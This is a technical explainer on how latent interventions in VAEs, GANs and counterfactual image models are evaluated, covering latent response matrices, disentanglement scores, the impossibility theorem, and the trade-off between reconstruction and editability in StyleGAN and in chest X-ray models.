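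To check the score, Zhu and colleagues compared it with one that does use labels, from Kim and Mnih's work on FactorVAE. Across many models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.82 on 3DShapes and 0.56 on dSprites. The weaker result came largely from β-VAEs with a high β. These models ignored shape and rotation, and a test based only on a model's own pictures can't reveal a factor that never appears in them. The models did keep position and size separate, so the network could easily distinguish their remaining coordinates. Without these models, the dSprites correlation was 0.79.

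The score also measures whether changes are recognisable, so it can be high even when they don't match a single factor. A coordinate that always makes an object both larger and redder, for example, would be easy to recognise. Dead coordinates, which have no visible effect when changed, lower the score, although Zhu and colleagues consider it a good sign when spare coordinates do nothing. About a third of the coordinates in their models of faces were dead. Pairs from different dead coordinates look the same, so if 10 of 30 coordinates are dead, even a perfect network can identify the changed coordinate in only about 70 per cent of pairs.

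### Re-encoding the decoded image

The encoder already turns pictures into coordinates, so researchers can use it to measure the decoder's output. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) decode a code z, encode the result, and call the new code the latent response. If f is the encoder's mean and g is the decoder, the response is h(z) = f(g(z)).

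Their reason for expecting this to work comes from how a VAE trains. Write a training code as s + u, where s is the encoder's mean for an image x and u is the random noise. The decoder has to produce the same image whatever the noise, so it learns to ignore changes of about that size. To first order, the round trip gives

$$h(s+u)\approx s+J_f\,\big(g(s)-x\big)+J_f\,J_g\,u$$

J_f and J_g are matrices of slopes that describe how quickly the outputs of the encoder and decoder change with their inputs. The middle term comes from the reconstruction error, and the last comes from noise that the decoder did not remove. If both are small, the round trip returns s. A difference between two responses then means that the decoder's outputs differ in a way the encoder can detect.

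Leeb and colleagues use this to measure how changing coordinate j affects every coordinate k:

1. Draw a code z from the prior, decode it and encode the picture, which gives h(z).
2. Replace coordinate j with a fresh draw, leave the rest alone, and call the result z⁽ʲ⁾.
3. Decode and encode again, which gives h(z⁽ʲ⁾).
4. Square the difference between the two responses in coordinate k.
5. Average over many draws, halve the average and take the square root.

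The results form the latent response matrix:

$$M_{jk}^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_k(z^{(j)})-h_k(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

The factor of one half makes the diagonal entry M_jj equal 1 when the encoder recovers both values of coordinate j exactly, because the average squared difference between two independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 is 2. An entry of 0 means that changing the coordinate makes no difference the encoder can detect, usually because the coordinate is dead. In a β-VAE with 24 coordinates and β = 4, trained on 3DShapes, Leeb and colleagues found that the diagonal entries fell into two clear groups, one near 0 and the other near 1. Researchers can therefore use these entries to find dead coordinates without inspecting traversals.

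The off-diagonal entries measure how much changing one coordinate changes the encoder's output for another. Suppose the round trip returns 0.9z₃ for coordinate 3 and z₇ + 0.4z₃ for coordinate 7. Replacing z₃ changes the response of coordinate 7 by 0.4 times the difference between the two draws. The mean square of this change is 0.16 × 2, and half of that has a square root of 0.4, so M₃₇ = 0.4. Replacing z₇ does not affect the response of coordinate 3, so M₇₃ = 0.

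Leeb and colleagues interpret a one-way effect like this as an arrow from coordinate 3 to coordinate 7 in a causal graph of the model. They suggest treating the coordinates as a pair if the two entries are similar and both well above zero. This can happen with a circular factor such as hue, because a single number can't represent a circle without a jump somewhere. In their 3DShapes model, coordinates 16 and 22 together represented the floor hue, and the encoded images formed ten clusters in the plane of those two coordinates, one for each hue.

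An off-diagonal entry is weaker evidence that one coordinate affects another than an arrow between them would imply. The encoder may encode the new picture inaccurately. Replacing a value can also produce a code unlike any in the data, and decoding and re-encoding then moves it back toward the data's codes by changing several coordinates at once.

Researchers can also train a model on the round trip of decoding a changed code and re-encoding the result. In *FlexCausal* (2026), the loss after an intervention is low only if re-encoding returns the changed coordinate at its new value and unrelated coordinates at their old values. The round trip is then no longer an independent check on the model, because the model was trained to pass it.

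### Linking responses to factors

The latent response matrix relates coordinates only to one another, so Leeb and colleagues need labels to find out which factor a coordinate affects. They use the labels to choose the replacement values. For example, they can encode 3DShapes images that differ only in object size, then swap the values of coordinate j among the codes. If the coordinate carries only hue, its value is nearly the same in all these codes and swapping does nothing. If it carries size, the swap changes the picture and the encoder should detect the difference.

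Repeating this for every factor c gives the conditioned response matrix, whose entry M*_cj is the response of coordinate j to swaps among images that differ only in factor c. (The paper's formula draws the starting code from the prior, which would make even a pure hue coordinate respond to the size images. The explanation in its text requires both values to come from the matched set.)

The causal disentanglement score (CDS) summarises the matrix. It adds up the largest entry for each coordinate and divides by the sum of all entries:

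$$\text{CDS}=\frac{\sum_j\max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j}M^*_{cj}}$$

Here is a small example with two factors and two coordinates.

| Factor | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hue | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The largest entries, 0.8 for coordinate 1 and 0.7 for coordinate 2, add up to 1.5, and all four entries add up to 1.8, so the ratio is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. The minimum ratio is one divided by the number of factors, here 0.5, and occurs when every coordinate responds equally to every factor. Leeb and colleagues rescale the ratio to make this minimum 0, which gives (0.83 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.67.

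If both coordinates responded only to size, the score would be a perfect 1, although nothing in the code would control hue. A model that has stopped representing most factors can therefore get a perfect score for the few it still represents. This may explain why, in the paper's appendix, a β-VAE with β = 8 had a CDS of 1.0 but a DCI disentanglement score of only 0.13 on one of the simulated versions of MPI3D.

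On 3DShapes, the different scores give similar rankings:

| Coordinates | β | CDS | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

CDS and DCI both rise with β, but CDS is higher in every row. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI is too low because it counts coordinates that merely correlate with a factor. Their supporting example comes from the model with 24 coordinates and β = 4, where the DCI importances identified coordinate 4 as a good predictor of scale, the dataset's name for object size. But the latent response matrix showed that changing coordinate 20 moved coordinate 4, but not the reverse. The conditioned response matrix identified coordinate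 20 as the one that mainly affected scale, and Leeb and colleagues conclude that it also affected shape through coordinate 4. Someone who relied on the predictive score to resize an object might therefore change the wrong coordinate.

This case illustrates how a prediction claim about a coordinate can be true when the decoder claim is false. However, it covers only one pair of coordinates in one model, and the measurements came from the model's own encoder. Measuring the decoded objects' sizes directly would be a stronger test.

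The general gap between DCI and CDS could also come from a difference in their formulas. Suter and colleagues set out the standard DCI formula, which takes each coordinate's shares of importance across the factors and subtracts their entropy from 1. For the small table above, that formula gives 0.36, while CDS gives 0.67. Leeb and colleagues write in their appendix that they computed both scores from their matrices in the same way. But if they used the standard formula for DCI, that score would be lower than CDS even where the two matrices were identical.

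### Consistency and restrictiveness

A single score can hide which part of a claim has failed. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split the claim that a coordinate controls size into two requirements:

- **Consistency:** as long as the coordinate stays fixed, the size stays fixed, whatever the other coordinates do.
- **Restrictiveness:** if only the coordinate changes, nothing except the size changes.

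In the traversal of the green cylinder, changing coordinate 3 altered only the width, so the coordinate was restricted to size over that sweep. But it was not consistent with size, because changing coordinate 5 also altered the width. An ordinary traversal changes one coordinate and holds the others fixed, so it can test only restrictiveness. To test consistency, an experimenter has to hold the coordinate of interest fixed and redraw all the others.

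In symbols, let z_I be the coordinate or group under test, and let z_R and z′_R be two independent draws of the rest. The group is consistent with its factor if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_I\big(g(z_I,z_R)\big)-e^*_I\big(g(z_I,z'_R)\big)\big\|^2=0$$

Here e*_I is an ideal instrument that measures the factor's true value from a picture. Restrictiveness has the same form, except that the group of coordinates varies, the other coordinates stay fixed, and the instrument measures all the other factors. If the coordinates are correlated, Shu and colleagues draw the new values from their conditional distribution given the fixed values, so the definitions don't require independent factors.

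A coordinate that has no effect on the decoded image automatically passes the test of restrictiveness. If a model always generates objects at the same size, every coordinate is consistent with size. Shu and colleagues rule out such cases by also requiring the model's images to have the same distribution as the real ones.

They prove that neither property implies the other for a single factor. But if a coordinate is consistent with its factor, all the other coordinates, taken together, are restricted to the remaining factors, because changing them can't affect that coordinate's factor. So if every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, every coordinate is also restricted to it, and the whole code is disentangled. Restrictiveness for every coordinate likewise implies consistency for every coordinate. It is therefore enough to establish either property for every coordinate when evaluating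 a full code, but a claim about a single coordinate requires testing both.

With real data the differences are never exactly zero, so Shu and colleagues divide by the difference between unrelated images:

$$\text{consistency score}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference when the factor is the same}}{\text{mean squared difference between random images}}$$

For example, if a size coordinate has a mean squared difference of 0.2 between images with the same size and 2.0 between random images, its score is 0.9.

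This example uses differences in the code because the score, as Shu and colleagues compute it, tests the encoder. No ideal instrument exists for measuring decoded pictures, so testing them would require an attribute predictor, which makes errors of its own. The encoder version avoids this problem by starting from real pictures. It needs only pairs of images known to share a factor, without knowing its value. This makes it practical for photographs, since it is easier to collect pictures of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.

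Shu and colleagues trained GANs, which have no encoder, so they fitted one afterwards to invert each generator. Across 864 models trained on 3DShapes, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, although most of the training methods were designed for only one of them. They could not explain the correlation, but they suspect it has led other researchers to think that training for consistency guarantees disentanglement. However, in a public collection of more than ten thousand trained models, they found one that was consistent but not restrictive for object colour in 3DShapes, and another that was restrictive but not consistent.

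### Changing the factor and watching the encoder

Suter and colleagues also test the encoder, but their interventional robustness score (IRS) is based on the worst case instead of the average. On a dataset such as dSprites, they calculate it for a coordinate in these steps:

1. Choose a factor, such as size, and one of its values.
2. Average the coordinate over all images with that value.
3. Among those images, find the one whose coordinate is furthest from the average, and record the distance.
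4. Repeat for every value of the factor and average the distances.
5. Divide by the largest distance of any image in the dataset from the coordinate's overall average, and subtract the result from 1.

If the worst distances for three sizes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3, and the largest distance in the whole dataset is 2.0, the score for size is 1 − 0.3/2.0 = 0.85. Suter and colleagues calculate this score for every factor, keep the highest, and treat that factor as the one the coordinate mainly represents. When factors are correlated, as with the 3D printers, the researchers give more weight to images of combinations the printers rarely produce.

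The worst case can expose problems that an average hides. Suter and colleagues trained five models on dSprites with ten coordinates each. On average, one coordinate of the DIP-VAE rose almost linearly with size. It ranked in the top 18 per cent of the 50 coordinates by predictive importance and in the top third by mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent by IRS, because changing a shape's position or orientation could move the coordinate a long way while size stayed the same. A robot that used this coordinate to judge size would therefore be badly wrong about some objects.

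The two scores also rank whole models differently. The β-TC-VAE had the highest IRS of the five, 0.72, and the lowest predictive importance score, 0.16, partly because it had few active coordinates and the two scores weight inactive ones differently in the average. IRS is also sensitive to single encoding errors because it uses the worst case. dSprites has only one image for each combination of factors, so one badly encoded image can determine the distance for a whole value of the factor.

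Although IRS leaves out the decoder, it agreed with CDS in the β-VAEs that Leeb and colleagues trained on 3DShapes. In the models with 12 coordinates, IRS rose from 0.44 at β = 1 to 0.63 at β = 8. The two measures disagreed on the real photographs of MPI3D, where the model with β = 4 had the highest IRS of the four models (0.75) but the lowest CDS (0.40). The model with β = 8 scored best on CDS.

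## Why can an autoencoder reconstruct well and still fail under intervention?

Reconstruction quality depends on the encoder and decoder together. If the encoder stores information in an odd arrangement and the decoder reverses that arrangement, the reconstructed images are just as good. A latent intervention changes the code before it is decoded, so its result depends on how the information is arranged there.

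Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, give the argument in one line. Let f be the encoder, g the decoder and b any function with an inverse, such as a rotation. A second model can apply b after the encoder and b⁻¹ before the decoder. For every image x,

$$g\big(b^{-1}(b(f(x)))\big)=g(f(x))$$

The two models rebuild every image identically, so no measure of reconstruction error can distinguish them. Their coordinates may still mean quite different things.

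Take pictures of a dot that vary in position p and brightness r, both measured in standard deviations from the average. One model stores p and r separately. The other stores their sum and difference, divided by √2:

$$u_1=\frac{p+r}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{p-r}{\sqrt2}$$

Its decoder first computes p = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and r = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, then draws the same dot as the first model. For a dot with p = 1 and r = 0.2, intervening on the first coordinate gives the following results.

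| Model | Code | Decoded position and brightness | After adding 1 to the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1.00, 0.20) | 1.00 and 0.20 | 2.00 and 0.20 |
| Mixed | (0.85, 0.57) | 1.00 and 0.20 | 1.71 and 0.91 |

In the mixed model, the intervention moves both factors by 0.71. An experimenter could move the position alone by adding 0.71 to both coordinates, but would have to know the right combination. The mixed code retains all the information about both factors, so a linear probe that uses both coordinates would predict them perfectly.

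The KL penalty of a VAE doesn't necessarily favour the separate code either. If the encoder records both factors with the same precision, the penalty depends only on that precision and the squared length of the mean code, and a rotation changes neither. The separate code has a lower penalty only if the factors need different precision, the case Burgess and colleagues used to explain β-VAE.

### The impossibility theorem

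The theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved turns this example into a general result. It assumes at least two factors that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is the product of the separate densities. Under that assumption, there are infinitely many invertible functions m that take the factors z to new variables m(z) with two properties:

- Every new variable depends on every factor. In symbols, ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.
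- The new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the original factors.

The rotation in the dot example is one such function when the factors are normally distributed. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. In those cases, one can transform each factor into a normal variable, rotate the variables, and then reverse the transformation.

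Suppose a method finds a code that matches the true factors of a dataset. Now imagine a second world in which the mixed variables are the true factors, and the process that generates images unmixes them before making each image. Each image is equally likely in both worlds. A method that receives only images will therefore return the same code in both, and that code will be wrong in at least one.

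*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), which first presented the theorem, drew this conclusion too. Collecting more images doesn't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with unlimited data, which would be enough for simple supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers to converge on the right answer.

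Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, though they expect something similar for dependent ones. The theorem also rules out only methods that would work for every possible way of generating images. Real images may have structure that a model can use, provided that the model is biased toward certain codes and that those codes happen to match the real factors. Both conditions depend on the dataset, so a method that separates the factors of dSprites may fail on photographs.

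### What extra information removes the ambiguity

Ahuja and colleagues list several kinds of information that narrow down the possible codes. Each adds a condition that the autoencoder must satisfy besides reconstructing perfectly.

| Extra information | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The process that makes the images is a polynomial of known degree | Shifts, rescaling and linear mixing |
| The same, and the range of each factor doesn't depend on the others | Order, shift and scale of the coordinates |
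| A polynomial process, and for each factor a set of images in which it never varies | Order, shift and scale of the coordinates |
| A smooth invertible process, and many such sets for each factor | Order, and a separate distortion of each coordinate, approximately |
| Pairs of images from before and after a change to the scene | Order, and a separate distortion of each coordinate |
| An extra label, given which the factors are independent | Order and scale of the coordinates |

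The polynomial condition rules out curved distortions. Suppose there is one true factor z and one learned coordinate ẑ, and the true process and the learned decoder are both quadratic. If they produce the same images, ẑ and ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a straight-line function of z. With several factors, the same reasoning still allows linear mixing, including the rotation in the dot example.

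The ranges of the factors can rule out that rotation. If position and brightness each vary freely between −1 and 1, their combinations fill a square. The mixed code fills the same square turned by 45 degrees, so when u₁ is at its maximum of 1.41, u₂ can only be 0. A researcher who requires every combination of coordinate values to occur will reject the mixed code. This works even if the factors are correlated, as long as every combination is possible. But the factors' ranges must have limits, which a normal distribution doesn't have.

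Researchers can learn more from a set of images in which one factor never varies. Suppose every image has brightness 0.2, while the position varies. Some coordinate should then be constant across the set. The second coordinate of the separate code is constant, but in the mixed code, u₁ = (p + 0.2)/√2 and u₂ = (p − 0.2)/√2 both change with position. The researcher needn't know the brightness, only that it stayed the same. Holding a factor fixed is an intervention on the scene, not on the code, and sometimes a researcher can instead select existing images that share a factor, such as background colour.

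Ahuja and colleagues measure the outcome with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They pair each coordinate with a factor, average the strengths of the correlations, and multiply by 100. The mixed code for the dot has an MCC of 71 because each of its coordinates has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor.

Their first experiments used artificial data from quadratic and cubic processes. With six independent, uniformly distributed factors and a quadratic process, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct had an MCC of 69, much like the mixed dot code, but a linear regression on the whole code predicted the factors with an R² of 1.00. The researchers then learned a linear transformation of the code from data sets in which one factor never varied, which raised the MCC to 100. In a similar experiment, the condition on ranges raised the MCC from 67 to 99. With mixtures of normal distributions,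 which have no edges, the MCC fell from 71 to 67.

They also tested images of two balls in a box, where the factors were each ball's horizontal and vertical positions. They trained an autoencoder with a 25-coordinate code on ordinary images and did not change it afterward. They then trained small networks to estimate the four factors from its code, using sets of images in which one factor was fixed at one of a known number of values.

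| Values at which each factor was fixed | MCC, independent positions | MCC, ball 2 depends linearly on ball 1 | MCC, ball 2 depends non-linearly on ball 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

All rows in a column use the same autoencoder, so their reconstruction error is the same. Alignment with the true factors still ranges from 33 to 88 when the positions are independent. The gain seems to come from the variety of values rather than the number of images, since the paper gives a single size for this training set, 20,000 images.

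The rise is not very surprising, because with one fixed value a flexible network can satisfy the condition by giving the same output for every image, learning almost nothing. With five values, it has to give a different output for each, which is close to training it on labels. Ahuja and colleagues measured only how well the second-stage outputs matched the factors. They didn't change those outputs and decode the result, so the experiment supports a claim about reading the factors but doesn't test whether they can be controlled.

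### Inputs that the decoder ignores

In the mixed dot code, every coordinate at least does something. A coordinate can also do nothing, even when it contains the right information, because the decoder gets that information from elsewhere. Suppose two coordinates both record an object's size s, and the decoder draws an object of size

$$\hat{s}=a z_1+(1-a)z_2$$

In an unchanged code, z₁ and z₂ both equal s, so the decoded size is correct for any value of a. Adding 1 to z₁ alone changes the size by a. If a is 0.1, the intervention has a tenth of the expected effect, and if a is 0, it has no effect.

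In *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) found that training music models with labels produced encoders that separated musical attributes well, but that changing the code did not always control those attributes in the decoded music.

The problem is common in conditional autoencoders, whose decoders receive a code and a set of labels, such as which digit an image shows. To change the digit, one encodes the image, keeps the code and changes the label. Mixing can occur even though the label's meaning is known in advance, because the code comes from an image of the digit and may record the digit too. Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026) explain in *CEPAE* that if training rewards only reconstruction, the code can carry all the information, and the decoder may then ignore the labels.

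Their own data are time series, such as the sales of a drug before and after its patent expires, and they want to estimate how sales would have developed without the expiry. Their remedy is to penalise the entropy of the code, which is a measure of how much information it can hold. If Z is the code and C stands for the labels and other inputs that the decoder receives directly, the entropy S(Z) splits into two parts:

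$$S(Z)=I(Z;C)+S(Z\mid C)$$

The first part is information that the code shares with C. The decoder already has this information, so the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse. The second part is everything else the decoder needs. A penalty on the total should therefore remove mostly the first part.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, found that labels can control a decoder's output when it generates new images but have no effect when it edits existing ones. This makes sense if the code of an existing image also contains information about its original label. The decoder has to rely on the label when the code is drawn at random, because such a code contains nothing about any particular image. During editing, the information in the code can conflict with the new label, and the decoder may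 use the code instead.

Their results on handwritten digits are consistent with this. When they used a standard conditional VAE to change the digit, the output showed the target digit 83 per cent of the time. With β = 3, which leaves less room in the code for redundant information, this rose to 98 per cent, but the model's overall fit to the data became slightly worse.

They also propose a more direct remedy, which they call counterfactual training. After ordinary training, they give the model random new labels for real images and decode the results. A separate model, called an attribute predictor, estimates the label from each decoded image, and they adjust the autoencoder until the estimates match the requested labels. A constraint keeps the original training objective from getting worse.

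On brain scans, the effect was large for some attributes. The average error fell from 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres for edits to the volume of the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), and from 64 to 25 millilitres for edits to total brain volume. However, the edited scans were scored with the same kind of predictors used in training, so some of the gain may come from images that suit the predictors rather than from more accurate edits.

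### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

A reconstruction test alone misses both kinds of failure. In *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) propose three tests based on properties that Pearl and David Galles proved hold in every causal model. Monteiro and colleagues treat encoding, changing and decoding as one function F(x, a, a*), where x is the image, a is its present attributes and a* is the requested ones.

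**Composition** tests a null intervention, which sets the attributes to the values they already have. The image should not change. With a distance d between images, the error after m repetitions is

$$\text{composition}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\;F^{(m)}(x,a,a)\big)$$

For an autoencoder, a single null intervention just encodes and decodes the image, so composition with m = 1 is the ordinary reconstruction error.

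**Reversibility** tests whether changing the attributes and then changing them back returns the original image:

$$\text{reversibility}^{(m)}=d\big(x,\;R^{(m)}(x)\big),\qquad R(x)=F\big(F(x,a,a^*),\,a^*,\,a\big)$$

This demand is fair only if the real change loses no information. Monteiro and colleagues note that nobody knows whether this is true for most real images.

**Effectiveness** tests whether the image has the attribute that the experimenter asked for. If F_k changes only attribute k, and P_k is an attribute predictor for it, then

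$$\text{effectiveness}_k=d_k\big(P_k(F_k(x,a_k,a_k^*)),\;a_k^*\big)$$

The distance d_k can be the size of the error for a continuous attribute such as hue. For a category such as a digit, Monteiro and colleagues report the percentage of correct results.

They tested several models on handwritten digits with random colours. For comparison, they included a model that returns its input unchanged and a VAE with its encoder removed, so that its code is random and contains no information about the original image. In the table, the two distances are errors, and the reversibility column refers to changes of digit.

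| Model | Composition error | Reversibility error | Requested digit appears | Hue error after a change of hue (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% | 33.0 |
| VAE without encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
| VAE, β = 1 | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| VAE, β = 2 | 6.86 | 9.10 | 99.5% | 1.3 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% | 1.6 |

The model that returns its input unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, but it fails on effectiveness. It produces the requested digit only about one time in ten, when the input already shows that digit. The VAE without an encoder nearly always produces the right digit but doesn't preserve the input's handwriting. A useful model has to do well on all three tests. Among the three working models, the GAN has the lowest composition error but also the lowest effectiveness, so the ranking depends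 on the test.

Repeating the null intervention exposes errors that are small the first time. Over ten rounds, the composition error of the VAE with β = 1 grew from 5.98 to 17.36, almost as high as without an encoder. Each round removed a little more of the original image, until the output was close to a random digit of the right kind.

Tests of composition and reversibility would not reveal that the dot code is mixed, because the null intervention returns the same dot, and so does adding 1 to u₁ and then subtracting it. The code fails only the effectiveness test, because the position moves by 0.71 instead of 1. To see the side effect, one must also measure the brightness. Monteiro and colleagues measured such side effects. When the hue in the training images depended closely on the digit, the VAE with β = 1 still drew the requested digit 97 per cent of the time. But the hue, which should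 have stayed the same, was off by 10.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for the model trained on random colours.

The study also tested a VAE on faces, with 42 groups of latent variables and labels for smiling and glasses. Keeping all 42 groups from the original photograph gave a composition error of 3.7 and an F1 score for smiling of 0.85 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). Keeping only 8 and letting the model generate the rest raised the F1 score to 0.93, but also raised the composition error to 20.9. The model followed the label less when it kept more of the photograph, as one would expect if the code already recorded the smile.

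### Fidelity and editability in StyleGAN

A similar conflict became well known among people who edit photographs with StyleGAN, a GAN that produces very realistic faces. StyleGAN has no encoder, so editing a photograph first requires finding a code from which the generator will redraw it, which is called inversion. The generator normally feeds the same code of 512 numbers to each of its layers, but many photographs have no good match among these codes. Allowing each layer its own code with arbitrary values gives 18 times as many numbers to adjust for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the match is much better.

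Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, argue that codes far from those the generator used in training give more faithful reconstructions but worse edits. To show this, they trained one encoder only to reconstruct images faithfully, and a second that also had to keep the codes for different layers similar to one another and close to the generator's usual codes. They then showed 87 people pairs of pictures and asked them to choose the more realistic one.

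| Images | Reconstruction error (LPIPS), first encoder | Reconstruction error (LPIPS), second encoder | Preferred the second encoder's reconstructions | Preferred the second encoder's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56% | 86% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74% | 82% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 94% | 87% |

LPIPS measures the distance between images using the features of a neural network instead of comparing them pixel by pixel, and 0 means no difference. For faces and horses, the encoder with the worse reconstruction gave clearly more convincing edits. For cars, the second encoder gave better edits with little or no increase in reconstruction error.

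The comparison covers only part of intervention quality, because participants judged how realistic the pictures looked, but not whether the edit had worked as intended or whether the person was still recognisable. Tov and colleagues also computed automatic measures of realism, which often contradicted each other. For edited faces, the first encoder scored better on one measure and the second scored better on the other.

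Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, replied that one can avoid most of the conflict by changing the generator. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the ordinary 512-number code that comes closest to the photograph.
2. Keep this code fixed and adjust the generator's weights slightly until it draws the photograph from that code.
3. Edit the code as usual and decode it with the adjusted generator.

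The first two steps take less than three minutes for each photograph. An extra term in training keeps the images from other codes nearly unchanged. Roich and colleagues compared the method with three others on 1,000 photographs of faces, and applied the same change of head angle in each.

| Method | Reconstruction error (LPIPS) | Rotation from the same edit | Identity similarity after single edits | Identity similarity after a 10° rotation |
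|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.40 | 15.0° | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Separate code for each layer | 0.34 | 11.2° | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Tov and colleagues' second encoder | 0.40 | 14.6° | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Adjusted generator | 0.09 | 14.9° | 0.90 | 0.78 |

With a separate code for each layer, the same edit turned the head only three quarters as far. A smaller turn changes less of the face, which makes identity look better preserved than it is. Roich and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal rotations. The adjusted generator still scored best, but at 10 degrees it beat the per-layer codes by only 0.01.

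So better reconstruction doesn't have to make editing worse; whether it does depends on where the model stores the additional detail. But this solution has a drawback for testing what a code represents. The details that the first step missed, such as face paint, are now in the generator's weights rather than the code, so no latent intervention can single them out. Each photograph also has its own decoder, so testing one doesn't fully test another.

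### Separating the two errors in chest X-rays

When a model has separate parts for reconstruction and editing, we can find out which part causes an error. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, which changes the patient's apparent age or sex, the X-ray's direction, or the presence of an effusion (fluid around the lungs). A VAE compresses the X-ray into a code. A second network, called a flow, gradually turns the code into noise, given the patient's current attributes. Running the flow backwards with new attributes produces a new code, which the VAE decodes.

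The flow is invertible, so running it forwards and backwards without changing the attributes (a null intervention) should return the original code. Any difference that remains should come mostly from the VAE. Xing and colleagues checked this by training the model on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays, and adapting different parts of the model to NIH-14, a collection from different scanners. As a control, they also adapted the model to CheXpert itself.

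| Parts adapted | Null-intervention error (LPIPS), NIH-14 | Null-intervention error (LPIPS), CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, with a small update | 0.092 | 0.024 |
| Flow, all weights | 0.106 | not reported |
| Flow, with a small update, and VAE | 0.015 | 0.025 |

Adapting the VAE reduced the error on the new X-rays by more than 80%. Retraining the entire flow did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from adjusting more weights. On CheXpert, where the VAE already suited the images, adapting it made no difference.

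Although the reconstructions became reliable, some edits did not. With the adapted VAE, the attribute predictor found the requested effusion status in only 57 per cent of the edited images, while changing the direction of the X-ray worked in 99 per cent. An effusion is a small, local feature, and a model can reconstruct it accurately without learning to add or remove it.

The same pattern appears when Xing and colleagues compare their model with three others. The table shows the results of changing the effusion status.

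| Model | Null-intervention error (LPIPS) | Effusion changed as requested | Sex unchanged | Reversibility error (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow that works directly on pixels | 0.011 | 50% | 98% | 0.034 |
| Xing and colleagues' model | 0.017 | 66% | 97% | 0.039 |
| Diffusion model | 0.032 | 34% | 98% | 0.058 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.045 | 99% | 77% | 0.246 |

The model with the best reconstructions made the requested change half the time, while the hierarchical VAE, which had the worst, made it 99 per cent of the time. These results don't show that poor reconstruction helps editing, because the diffusion model reconstructed worse than both flows and also had the lowest success rate. The hierarchical VAE succeeded so often by changing too much. In nearly a quarter of its images, the predicted sex no longer matched the patient's. Its error in apparent age was more than twice that of the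 other models, and its images looked far less realistic.

SDXL, a general-purpose image generator that follows text instructions, failed in another way. It reproduced X-rays accurately when no change was requested, with a null-intervention error of only 0.015. But when instructed to change the effusion, it often changed other features too. The sex matched the original in just 68 per cent of images, and the reversibility error was 0.488.

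### When poor reconstruction does limit interventions

Good reconstruction is not enough, but some reconstruction errors do put a ceiling on what interventions can achieve. The clearest case is information that the encoder has discarded. If two images x₁ and x₂ have the same code, then for any change T to the code,

$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g\big(T(f(x_1))\big)=g\big(T(f(x_2))\big)$$

If two images have the same code, they will still decode to identical images after the same edit. The β-VAE that ignored orientation on dSprites, for instance, gives hearts with different tilts nearly the same code. An experimenter can enlarge such a heart, but can't preserve its tilt or copy that tilt to another heart. Xing and colleagues accept that their model has the same limit, because its flow works on the VAE's code and can't recover any detail the VAE has lost.

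The decoder can also limit what an intervention can change. If it can't render thin lines, no code will produce them, and an intervention meant to add glasses will produce a smudge at best. Some remedies for ignored labels also reduce detail. Garriga and colleagues warn that a stronger KL penalty or a shorter code may force a VAE to use its labels, but that the lost detail harms the edited outputs too.

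The location of the error in the image matters more than its total size. Comparing the result with the decoded baseline removes most of any error that is the same in both images, such as a blurred background. An error in the same place as the edit is harder to remove. When Xing and colleagues adapted only the flow, the null intervention itself distorted the area around the lungs, where an effusion would appear.

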